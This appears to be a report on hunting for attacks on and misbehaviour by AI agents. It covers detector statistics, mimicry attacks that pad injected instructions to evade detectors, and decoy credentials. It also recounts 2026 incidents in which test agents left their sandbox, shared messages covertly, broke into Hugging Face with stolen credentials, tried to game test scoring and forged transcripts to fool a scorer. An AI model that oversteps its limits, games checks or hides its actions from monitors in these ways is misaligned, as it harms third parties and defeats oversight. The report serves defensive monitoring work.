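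Even so, its false positive rate varied widely between benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift, where more than a quarter of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult cases. A published rate may therefore not hold for a company's own agents.

### How the tests differ from real traffic

Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors, including most of those described here. Where the test data mixed harmless and hostile sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. Successful attacks are probably a small share of sessions in practice, so precision would be much lower than in these tests. At a 2% attack rate, their detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alerts for each true one.

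The staged sessions are also short. Normal traces in the TraceAegis scenarios average about five calls for the clinic and nine for purchasing, but a coding agent may make hundreds. Some detectors would discard much of a long session. The sequence detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues uses only the last 16 calls, so it could miss a theft followed by an hour of ordinary work. Zavrak's embeddings cover only the first 512 characters of each argument or response, so they miss any instruction that appears later in a long document.

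Most importantly, the attackers in these tests rarely try to avoid detection. Only one of the eleven evaluations, that of a detector called Praetor, included attackers who adapted to the detector. Strong results against fixed attacks are weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who can see which attempts succeed and change methods.

### Imitating normal behaviour

Security researchers knew about this problem long before language models. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that learned the normal order of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. They showed that an attacker could add calls with no useful effect to make every short run of calls look normal, and the attack would still work.

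An agent's baseline has the same weakness wherever an attacker can influence what it measures. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tended to have shorter tool responses, and several detectors had learned to use this. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each response that carried an injected instruction. Recall fell from 77% to 3% for the detector that used behaviour and tool counts, and from 68% to zero for the sequence detector. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent, so the test shows that the detectors were fragile but doesn't establish how well such an attack would work.

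Imitating normal behaviour is harder in some ways for an attacker who uses planted text, because he can't dictate every call the agent makes in response and may not know what is normal for that agent. Imitation also limits what he can do. If the invoicing agent usually reads 40 records a session, an attacker who stays near that number needs about 250 sessions to take 10,000 records.

Teams should therefore prefer features that an attacker can't change without giving up part of his goal. He can easily lengthen a document and can often add a harmless call. But if he wants customer records sent to his own server, the agent has to read them and send them to an address it has never used before.

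## How many alerts will be false, and what reduces them?

An email to an address an agent has never used before may be part of a theft, but agents also write to new customers. Harmless sessions greatly outnumber hostile ones, so even a detector that rarely flags a harmless session can produce mostly false alerts.

### The precision formula

Suppose a company's agents run N sessions a day and a share p of them is hostile. A detector with recall r flags rNp of the Np hostile sessions. With a false positive rate f, it also flags fN(1 − p) of the N(1 − p) harmless ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N and gives the precision:

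precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A hypothetical company has 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them hostile, so the hostile fraction p is 0.0001. Its detector has a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071, the rates Zavrak measured for XGBoost. The detector raises about 9 true alerts and 7,100 false ones a day, so its precision is about 0.13%. If each alert took ten minutes to investigate, the company would need about 148 analysts working eight-hour days.

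Reducing false positives would improve precision much more than improving recall would. Halving the false positive rate would double precision to 0.26%, while catching all ten attacks would raise it only to 0.14%.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision if recall stays at 92.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 7,099 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 48% |

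To hold false alerts to 30 a day, the company needs a false positive rate near 0.03%. The last column is optimistic, because a team usually lowers the false positive rate by raising the alert threshold, which also means missing some attacks. If recall fell to 50%, 5 of the day's 35 alerts would be true, a precision of 14%.

The result also depends on p, which no company knows. If only one session in ten days were hostile, a false positive rate of 0.03% would produce about 300 false alerts for each attack.

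Most published tests are too small to show that a detector achieves such a rate. *From Noise to Signal* compared two conventional monitoring tools with three language models on 75 scenarios, of which 24 were normal. The model with the highest recall, Meta's Llama, raised false alarms on 2 of the 24 (8.3%). One of the conventional tools, OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, raised none but missed 38 of the 51 anomalies. With only 24 normal scenarios tested, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 12%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, a team would need to test about 10,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and Zavrak's main dataset contains 605.

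### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore how rare an event is when they interpret a test for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

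Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten. Even with perfect recall, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. With 70% recall at that rate, about 58% would be true. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be true.

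He doubted that a security officer would keep investigating alarms if even half of them were false. No one had tested this on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He found that, in published results, the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times higher than his requirement allowed. Some detectors that searched for known attacks came close to meeting it, though he questioned whether their results would hold outside the tests.

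Axelsson conceded that his assumptions fit a quick attack better than an intruder who poses as a legitimate user for a long time, which gives the detector many chances. A detector that flags only 5% of hostile sessions has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20, if detections are independent. A team hunting for long intrusions can therefore accept a high threshold and low recall per session, but a team worried about a single fraudulent payment can't, because the detector has only one chance to catch it.

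The fallacy is still common in research. In *Recurrent Biases and Fallacies in Dataset-Driven Intrusion Detection Research*, Muhammad (2026) examined studies published between 2020 and 2024 and listed it among five errors that recur consistently.

### What is different about agents

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why companies seldom used machine learning to detect intrusions although it worked well in other fields. They argued that finding attacks is a different kind of problem. Learning systems are better at recognising things that resemble their training examples than at finding something new. Network traffic also varies so much that normal activity is hard to define, and mistakes do more harm than in, say, product recommendations. An analyst also can't tell from an anomaly score what happened or whether it matters.

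*SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that practitioners were still sceptical of research in this area, partly because many papers overlook practical deployment issues. According to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), rules remain the dominant method on host records, and analysts need to be able to interpret and adapt them to their own systems.

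Some agents are easier to monitor than a network. An invoicing agent with three tools, for example, has a much narrower range of normal behaviour than an office network. An analyst can also read the user's request and the agent's tool calls, which often explain an anomaly better than a list of network connections.

Frequent changes to agents increase the number of false alerts. Suppose one agent runs 1,000 of the company's 100,000 daily sessions, and its developers rewrite its prompt. If half of its sessions then exceed the threshold, that agent alone would cause 500 false alerts in a day, when the whole company normally has 30.

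If each session contains 20 tool calls and the detector scores every call separately, it makes two million decisions a day. A false positive rate of 0.03% per call would then give 600 false alerts a day instead of 30. Analysts can still receive fewer cases if software first groups the flagged calls from each session. *SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, 2026) points out that security operators triage high-level reports, not the individual samples that a classifier flags. A team estimating its workload should therefore count the reports that analysts open after this grouping.

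### What one alert per 60,000 prompts means

Salesforce's pilot, which compares each session with the history of its user, agent and organisation, raised fewer than 30 alerts a day from about 1.8 million prompts, or roughly one per 60,000. This rate doesn't show how many of the alerts were false, because flagging 30 sessions at random each day would produce about as many alerts, almost all of them false.

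The figure limits how high the false positive rate can be. If users sent five prompts per session on average, the platform would have 360,000 sessions a day, and 30 alerts could flag at most 1 in 12,000 harmless sessions. But precision could still be anything from 0 to 100%, and recall could be close to zero. Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false. In Axelsson's network, about 98% of them were false at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

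Salesforce's accounts of the system give neither precision nor recall. A company can estimate its own precision by recording what analysts conclude about each alert, if the analysts investigate carefully enough to be right. Recall is harder to estimate. If 1 session in 10,000 is hostile, an analyst will have to read thousands of randomly chosen unflagged sessions to find one attack that the detector missed. Staging attacks is more practical. If staff stage 50 attacks and the system flags 30, its recall is 60% for attacks like those, though real attackers may use other methods.

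### How security teams rate their own baselines

A survey by the security company Abnormal AI suggests that many organisations don't yet have useful baselines for agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining them, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

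One possible reason for the split is that many organisations don't keep such baselines. About half of the respondents said they had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Yet about 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. That seems doubtful for most of them, because fewer had baselines for service accounts and agents than for sign-ins. Some may have been thinking of simple scripts, which behave more regularly than people.

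These answers are opinions about the respondents' own organisations, and someone who calls a baseline extremely effective may never have measured how many attacks it misses. Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *2026 Attack Landscape Report* describes its product as an anomaly detection engine that analyses identity and behavioural signals. The survey is better evidence that security staff disagree about their readiness than of how well any baseline works. Whether the percentages apply to other companies depends partly on who took part and how Abnormal AI recruited them.

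### Combining independent signals

A team can reduce false alerts by requiring several signs before it raises one. Suppose the invented company uses three detectors, each with a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071, and investigates only sessions that all three flag. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

recall = 0.927³ ≈ 0.80

false positive rate = 0.071³ ≈ 0.00036

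The company would then have about 8 true alerts and 36 false ones a day. This would raise precision from 0.13% to 18%, but the company would miss about one more attack a day.

In practice the errors will overlap, as they can between Salesforce's three baselines, but probably less if the signals come from different records. For example, a trace might show that an agent opened a document from outside the company, and the network log that the same session contacted an unfamiliar server. The document could be a new supplier's first invoice, but that would not normally explain the contact with the server.

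An attacker who knows the rule can avoid an alert by evading just one of the required detectors. A team can reduce this risk by also raising an alert when any one detector gives a very high score, though this brings back some false alerts. Running three detectors also takes more computing than running one.

*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that added components for relationships and timing did not consistently improve detection. They increased running time and memory use, and made the results sensitive to how the threshold was set. A team may therefore gain more by adding an independent source of records than by analysing the same trace with a larger model.

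### Adding context

Many anomalies can be explained by records that the detector doesn't read, such as change tickets, in which staff request and approve changes like giving an agent a new tool. If the invoicing agent uses a new export tool the day after staff approve it, an analyst can close the alert in a minute, or software can close it automatically.

Suppose the company has 5 true and 30 false alerts a day, and tickets explain 24 of the false ones. Closing those 24 raises precision from 14% to 45%. But a vague ticket can also cover an attack. "Maintenance on finance systems this week" would cover almost anything an intruder did to those systems, so an alert should close automatically only if the ticket names the agent, the action and the time. Someone other than the agent must also have approved the ticket, because an agent with access to the ticket system could otherwise write one to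 justify its own actions. Keeping tickets this precise takes staff time, and emergency repairs often happen before anyone has written a ticket.

A team can also use context to find where attacks are more likely. Suppose 2,000 of the company's sessions each day read material from outside and then send data out, and 8 of the 10 hostile sessions are among them. In this group, 0.4% of sessions are hostile, 40 times the overall share. The original detector, used only on this group, would raise about 7 true alerts and 141 false ones, a precision of 5%. It would miss the other two attacks, so the team would need another method to catch them.

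The most useful context for judging an agent's action is often the task it was given. Pogorelec notes that a security team may need to know what somebody asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the task. Reading payroll records may be normal in a session that began with a request for a salary report but alarming in one that began with a question about office hours.

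### MITRE's ambiguous techniques

Many actions look the same in the logs whether an attacker or an employee performs them. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls an ATT&CK technique ambiguous if its observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. The Center's earlier work identified three kinds of context that help: peripheral, chain-level and technique-level. These are roughly the circumstances around an action, the actions before and after it, and the details of the action itself. If an agent emails a file, the peripheral context might be the user's role and the time of day, the chain-level context might be the document the agent had just read, and the technique-level context might be the file's size and recipient.

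*Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) describes a score for choosing logs. The score uses six metrics to rank log sources for a given technique or for a group of techniques with the same aim.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How rich and precise the data are |
| Noise | How many records the source generates |
| Timeliness | How soon the record arrives after the activity |
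| Robustness | How hard it is for an attacker to evade detection |
| Coverage | How many ways of carrying out the technique the source can detect |
| Context | How much the source contributes to judging intent |

The first three describe the source in general, while the others depend on the technique. The researchers list cost separately because it differs between teams.

If an agent emails a file to a thief, the agent's trace would probably score well on context because it shows the request and the preceding steps. It would score worse on robustness if the agent can alter its own logs. The mail server's log would be harder to evade but would show less about why the agent sent the message. A team that can collect only one of them has to decide whether weaker robustness or missing context matters more.

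The score ranks log sources, not alerts, so an analyst can't use it to decide whether a particular email was theft. The project is built on ATT&CK, and a team that wants to apply it to AI-specific techniques will have to score them itself. Companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike helped validate the method, and the researchers used an AI model to extend their manual scores to more cases. Cunningham and Feffer publish no before-and-after figures for false positives and ask readers to report how their own figures change.

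### Ranking within a daily budget

A team can fix the number of alerts it investigates instead of fixing a threshold. If its analysts have time for 30 sessions a day, the software ranks the day's sessions and sends them the top 30. The workload then stays the same on a busy day or after a badly calibrated update.

The invented company has 10 hostile sessions a day, so with a budget of 30 alerts a day, even a perfect ranking would give a precision of only 33%. On a day with 300 hostile sessions, the analysts would see at most a tenth of them. A budget therefore needs an exception for sudden increases in the number of high scores.

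A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that attacks will reach the top of the list. Zavrak's XGBoost detector had an AUROC of 0.975, which means that a hostile session outranks 97.5% of harmless sessions on average. With 99,990 harmless sessions, an average of about 2,500 would rank above each attack. Some attacks would rank much higher and others much lower, so a team choosing a detector should ask how many attacks appear among the 30 sessions it ranks highest.

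An attacker can try to fill the list by making one agent behave strangely but harmlessly in 40 sessions, which may push the theft out of the top 30. Updates can have the same effect by accident. The team can limit how many places one agent may take and merge similar sessions into one report, but then an analyst has to check that the report doesn't include a theft among the harmless sessions.

Ranking sessions by possible harm as well as by probability also makes sense. A session with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss has an expected loss of $10,000, while one with a 20% chance of causing a $5,000 loss has an expected loss of $1,000. The first should rank higher, even though it will almost always turn out to be harmless. This deliberately lowers precision, which may make analysts less attentive. Axelsson believed that people who received a stream of false alarms would learn to ignore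 alarms, even if they had time to investigate every one. Analysts should know why a session is on the list, so that they don't take a harmless result as a sign that the detector is broken.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key, file or record that no legitimate process uses, planted so that any use of it raises an alert. For example, a team might put a fake cloud key in a configuration file on the machine where an agent runs. The key has no permissions, but the cloud provider logs any attempt to use it. The alert would be set off by an intruder who copies the file and tries every key in it, or by an agent that looks for other credentials to use when its own login fails.

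Decoys avoid most of the base-rate problem because harmless sessions almost never trigger them. Suppose the company's decoys catch 2 of its 10 hostile sessions each day and cause one false alert a month. Over 30 days they would produce 60 true alerts and 1 false one, which is a precision of 98% but a recall of only 20%.

Agents make it harder to keep legitimate processes away from a decoy. A coding agent searching a whole repository may open the file with the fake key, and so may a backup program or a scanner looking for exposed passwords. The team should treat reading the file as a weak sign and using the key as a strong one. If the name of a fake customer in the sales database appeared in an outgoing email, that would also be useful evidence, but an invoicing agent might simply have sent that customer a bill. The team has to exclude the fake record from normal work without labelling it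 in a way an intruder would notice.

Each decoy should be unique to one location, so that an alert shows which file or machine the intruder reached. Someone has to keep a list of the decoys where agents can't read it and replace any decoys that become known. Decoys don't detect attacks that never touch them. If a planted instruction makes the invoicing agent use its own token to email a real ledger, the agent has no reason to try a decoy key.

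## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about detection?

Published detection rates mostly come from attacks that researchers staged. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Both companies later published enough dates and records to show what their staff noticed, what they missed and how long each step took. Three other incidents from 2026 also allow a comparison of delays.

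### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

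METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had turned part of Artifactory into a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

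On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal configuration data, and credentials from Hugging Face's systems were on the board within half an hour. The first confirmed command ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, they had run code on 41 servers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

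Hugging Face saw the attack as an outsider using stolen credentials, while OpenAI saw it as agents exceeding their assignment. Hugging Face, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues, outside investigators who read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass.

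### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise in its security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company discovered the incident by correlating several such signs. The company doesn't say when its first alert came, but it cut off access on Monday 13 July, so it must have noticed within about two days of the first command.

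TryHackMe, a security training company, reports that Hugging Face lost time because its system didn't raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The investigators then had to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Teams that plan to use a language model in an investigation should therefore test beforehand whether it will process logs that contain attack commands.

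On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know who had attacked it or which model the agents used. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. The last column counts from 11 July, when the agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face server.

| Date | What staff or monitoring noticed | What happened next | Days from the breach |
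|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued | 46 before |
| 27 June | An alert for port sweeping, in which a program checks which network services respond | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server | 6 before |
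| 19 July | An alert for unusual identity-related calls by accounts linked to Artifactory | Responders stopped the test and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face | 8 after |

After rebuilding Artifactory, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Responders had found the message board eight days before the rebuild, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it when the rebuild took place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

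The alert on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, not the one at Hugging Face. It came eight days and seven hours after the first data left Hugging Face's server. Responders then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud store. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert.

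OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

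OpenAI made a public statement the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after a disclosure that named no attacker.

### Which baselines could have shown the attack?

The following is analysis, not a finding of the investigators. It covers the anomalies a hunter could have found before or during the attack if the necessary logs existed and someone was reading them.

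Outbound connections would probably have given the clearest early sign at OpenAI. A package server needs to contact only a limited set of package sources, which a team can list in advance. On 8 July, just over three days before the breach, agents used the package server, Artifactory, to reach the Chromium browser's public bug tracker, which has no obvious place on such a list. Requests to Hugging Face would have been harder to judge, because AI researchers often download models and datasets from there.

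At Hugging Face, the agents' control program fetched a file of commands every five seconds from a public dataset on the company's own site. A hunter looking for unfamiliar destinations would have missed this. The regular timing would have been a more useful clue. At that rate, one server requests the same file 17,280 times a day, although a health check or a badly written job could produce a similar pattern.

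Shared files were another possible source. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in the part of Artifactory the agents used as their main board, fewer than 5% of the entries that weren't messages looked like ordinary package use. Most of the rest seemed to come from attempts to cheat on cyber tests. The estimate is based on a copy OpenAI collected on 20 July, so the proportion may have been different before the attack. A jump in the number of entries would have been ambiguous, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each could legitimately have installed packages. Comparing the entries with the names of real packages would have worked better, because a directory whose name contains a request for help matches no package.

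The best sign in the use of credentials came earlier, on 26 June, when agents created two administrator accounts on Artifactory. No test required creating such accounts, so a rule that reported every new one could have exposed the compromise that day. Responders found evidence of it nine days later, on 5 July, because the server had stopped working.

At Hugging Face, agents used credentials belonging to several users and then others taken from its servers. A processing server's identity suddenly listing about 54 clusters would have been much more suspicious than a user's token appearing at a new address. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends watching for machine identities that behave like a very fast person. Decoy credentials might also have helped, since the agents tested many of the keys they found. A decoy among Hugging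 Face's stored secrets could have raised an alert on the Saturday evening, but someone would have had to see it.

Counting actions would have been less useful. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, from noze, lists how many attacker actions Hugging Face reconstructed for each day.

| Day | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
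| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The count fell by 70% the day before the break-in, so anyone watching only the volume might have concluded that the trouble was ending. Hugging Face also couldn't have counted all of these actions as they happened, because it reconstructed them afterwards from logs on a sandbox the agents had used.

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving messages in Artifactory since 12 May. A baseline learned in the four weeks before 7 July would have treated this message board as normal, along with internet access through Artifactory and nine days of administrator access. A declared list of what the server and its accounts were for would have avoided this.

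Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so knowing which tasks these were could have narrowed the search. A hunter with time to read only a few sessions would have done well to start with agents that had worked on one of them for a long time.

Elastic maps the stages of the attack to detection rules it already sells, which look for behaviour such as credential theft and movement between clusters. It did this after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The mapping suggests conventional rules cover many of the steps, but it doesn't show how many harmless events the same rules would have flagged on Hugging Face's servers that weekend.

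### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, some of them fragments of larger files, and estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, but resets of the agents' environments had erased parts of many of them. Agents communicated outside the board too, for example through Hugging Face datasets.

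The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed those times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The missing times would also make it hard to match a tool call to an entry in Hugging Face's logs, because two events a minute apart could appear in the wrong order.

Some records were also false. Agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. The investigators found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed a more careful forgery. This supports comparing an agent's trace with host records that the agent can't change. Agents also had administrator access to Artifactory before OpenAI copied the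 message board. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents had altered the board significantly, but couldn't rule it out.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. These agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One transcript showed an agent using stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. The figures of 1,200 agents and 700 attackers are therefore careful estimates.

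OpenAI also decided what the outsiders could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal starting date, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings and the response on 19 July, although the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings.

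### The Medicare, Anthropic and Google incidents

The other incidents took longer to become known. One occurred on 18 June at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. In September Google confirmed breaches that had occurred during a test in May. The July and September dates are when the public learned of the incidents, and either company may have known much earlier. The table gives a range where only the month is known.

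| Incident | Activity | Who noticed, and when | Notification or disclosure | Time since the activity began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from its own records | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Public on 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face, from OpenAI's records | 11–13 July | OpenAI, on 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | Government told on 10 September | 84 days |
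| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Evaluations dating back to April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Public on 30 July | 91–120 days for a breach in April |
| Breaches in Google's case | May | Google, by September | Confirmed in September | 93–152 days |

The last column mixes the time taken to discover an incident with the time taken to report it, so it shouldn't be used to rank the companies' detection systems. The dates for Anthropic and Google aren't enough to separate the two.

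### Failures to record, look, attribute and notify

A better anomaly detector would have shortened only some of these delays.

No detector can use a record that doesn't exist or can't be trusted. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. Detectors also couldn't use the missing action times or the parts of the record that resets had erased.

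Sometimes the records exist but nobody examines them in time. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning (chain of thought), but mainly in agents that its staff used for coding. When it later searched old training records for the model behind most of the attack, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one training run. A detector could help with this kind of failure, but it would have helped less on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the right test and staff decided to let the test continue. A better detector would also have helped Hugging Face less than a better way of getting its weekend alert to a person.

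Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare evidence to attribute the attack. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who controlled the agents, and OpenAI, which could identify its own agents, had not yet connected them with the breach. They established the link the day they compared credentials and found a match. Hugging Face might have asked OpenAI sooner if it had recognised the company's hostname earlier, but the published accounts don't include when it first saw the name.

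OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection but took at least ten days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare incident. Faster detection in June would have helped, but no detector could have shortened the delay in telling the government, because notification is a decision people make after they know about an incident.

### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing, and says it aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also adding sensors on host machines, decoys, and a common baseline of monitoring for identities, networks and administrative actions across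 its research systems.

These measures address the failure to look, and the rule about pausing addresses the decision made on 27 June. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it gives no false positive rate, and it improved its detection of this behaviour after it knew what had happened. Staff would have to resolve each false alarm within half an hour or interrupt the research, so if there were many, they might again decide that a test could continue.

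OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, who decides whether to stop a test, and when to notify other organisations. These rules may do more than the monitor to prevent a repeat of June, when responders knew about the message board but the leaders did not.

### A selected sample

These incidents can't show how often agents break into other organisations' systems or how long the break-ins usually go unnoticed, because companies can publish only the incidents they discover and may not publish all of those. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because hundreds of agents were active at once, and OpenAI noticed an intrusion into its own network. A single agent that quietly used one stolen key might have alerted neither company.

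The known detection delays also likely understate the typical delay, because an intrusion from July that takes six months to discover would still be unknown in early October. Most of the known cases involve AI developers testing powerful models, sometimes with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary company's invoicing agent. They do show that old records are worth searching again. OpenAI reviewed millions of past sessions after the July attack, and other companies that have kept their session records can search them for the same signs.

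## What does a complete hunt look like, step by step?

PEAK, short for "Prepare, Execute, and Act with Knowledge", is a threat-hunting procedure published by the security company Splunk. In the prepare phase, hunters choose a topic, research it, and decide which systems and dates to search. In the execute phase, they collect and analyse the records from those systems. In the act phase, they document the results, turn them into permanent detections where they can, and inform the people responsible for the systems.

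Splunk's *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* presents PEAK as an update of two older frameworks, one that Sqrrl published in 2015 and one that the Dutch Payments Association created in 2018. David Bianco worked on all three. According to TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting*, he regrets treating hunting as a single phase in the Sqrrl version, which ignored preparation and planning.

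PEAK has three kinds of hunt, including hypothesis hunts, which start from a suspicion about what an attacker may be doing, and baseline hunts, which start from a set of records. A baseline hunt suits a team that has just begun to collect agent traces and doesn't know what they normally contain. In *Baseline Hunting with the PEAK Framework*, Bianco suggests taking 30 to 90 days of data, summarising the usual values in each important field, and investigating the rare ones. If an agent made thousands of tool calls in that time but used one tool only twice, the hunter would read those two calls.

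A model-assisted hunt uses a statistical model, such as a classifier or a clustering algorithm, to produce leads. In *Model-Assisted Threat Hunting (M-ATH) with the PEAK Framework*, Fetterman recommends it only when simpler methods, such as filtering and counting, aren't accurate enough, because models take more time and expertise to build and interpret.

### Writing a hypothesis that can fail

A topic such as "data theft" is too broad to test. Bianco's *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework* narrows it to theft through DNS tunnelling, which hides data in the requests computers make to look up web addresses, and then to the theft of financial data by that method. It also has the hunter write down the actor, if the hunter has one in mind; the behaviour; the location in the network; and the evidence, meaning which records to search and what the activity would look like in them.

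Hunters can take hypotheses from ATLAS or from published incidents, such as the use of stolen credentials against Hugging Face. The table lists one hypothesis for each AI asset.

| Asset | Hypothesis | Records needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | In September, someone used a stolen build token to download a private model | Downloads with identity, file and network address; build and deployment records | Every download with a build token matches an approved job and came from the build servers |
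| Training dataset | Someone used an annotator's account to relabel phishing messages as safe | Both versions of the dataset; the account behind each change; correction requests | Every such change matches an approved correction, and a second annotator agrees with the new labels |
| Inference API | An outsider is calling models with the translation application's key | Calls with key, time and network address; the application's own log | Every call came from the application's servers and matches a request in its log |
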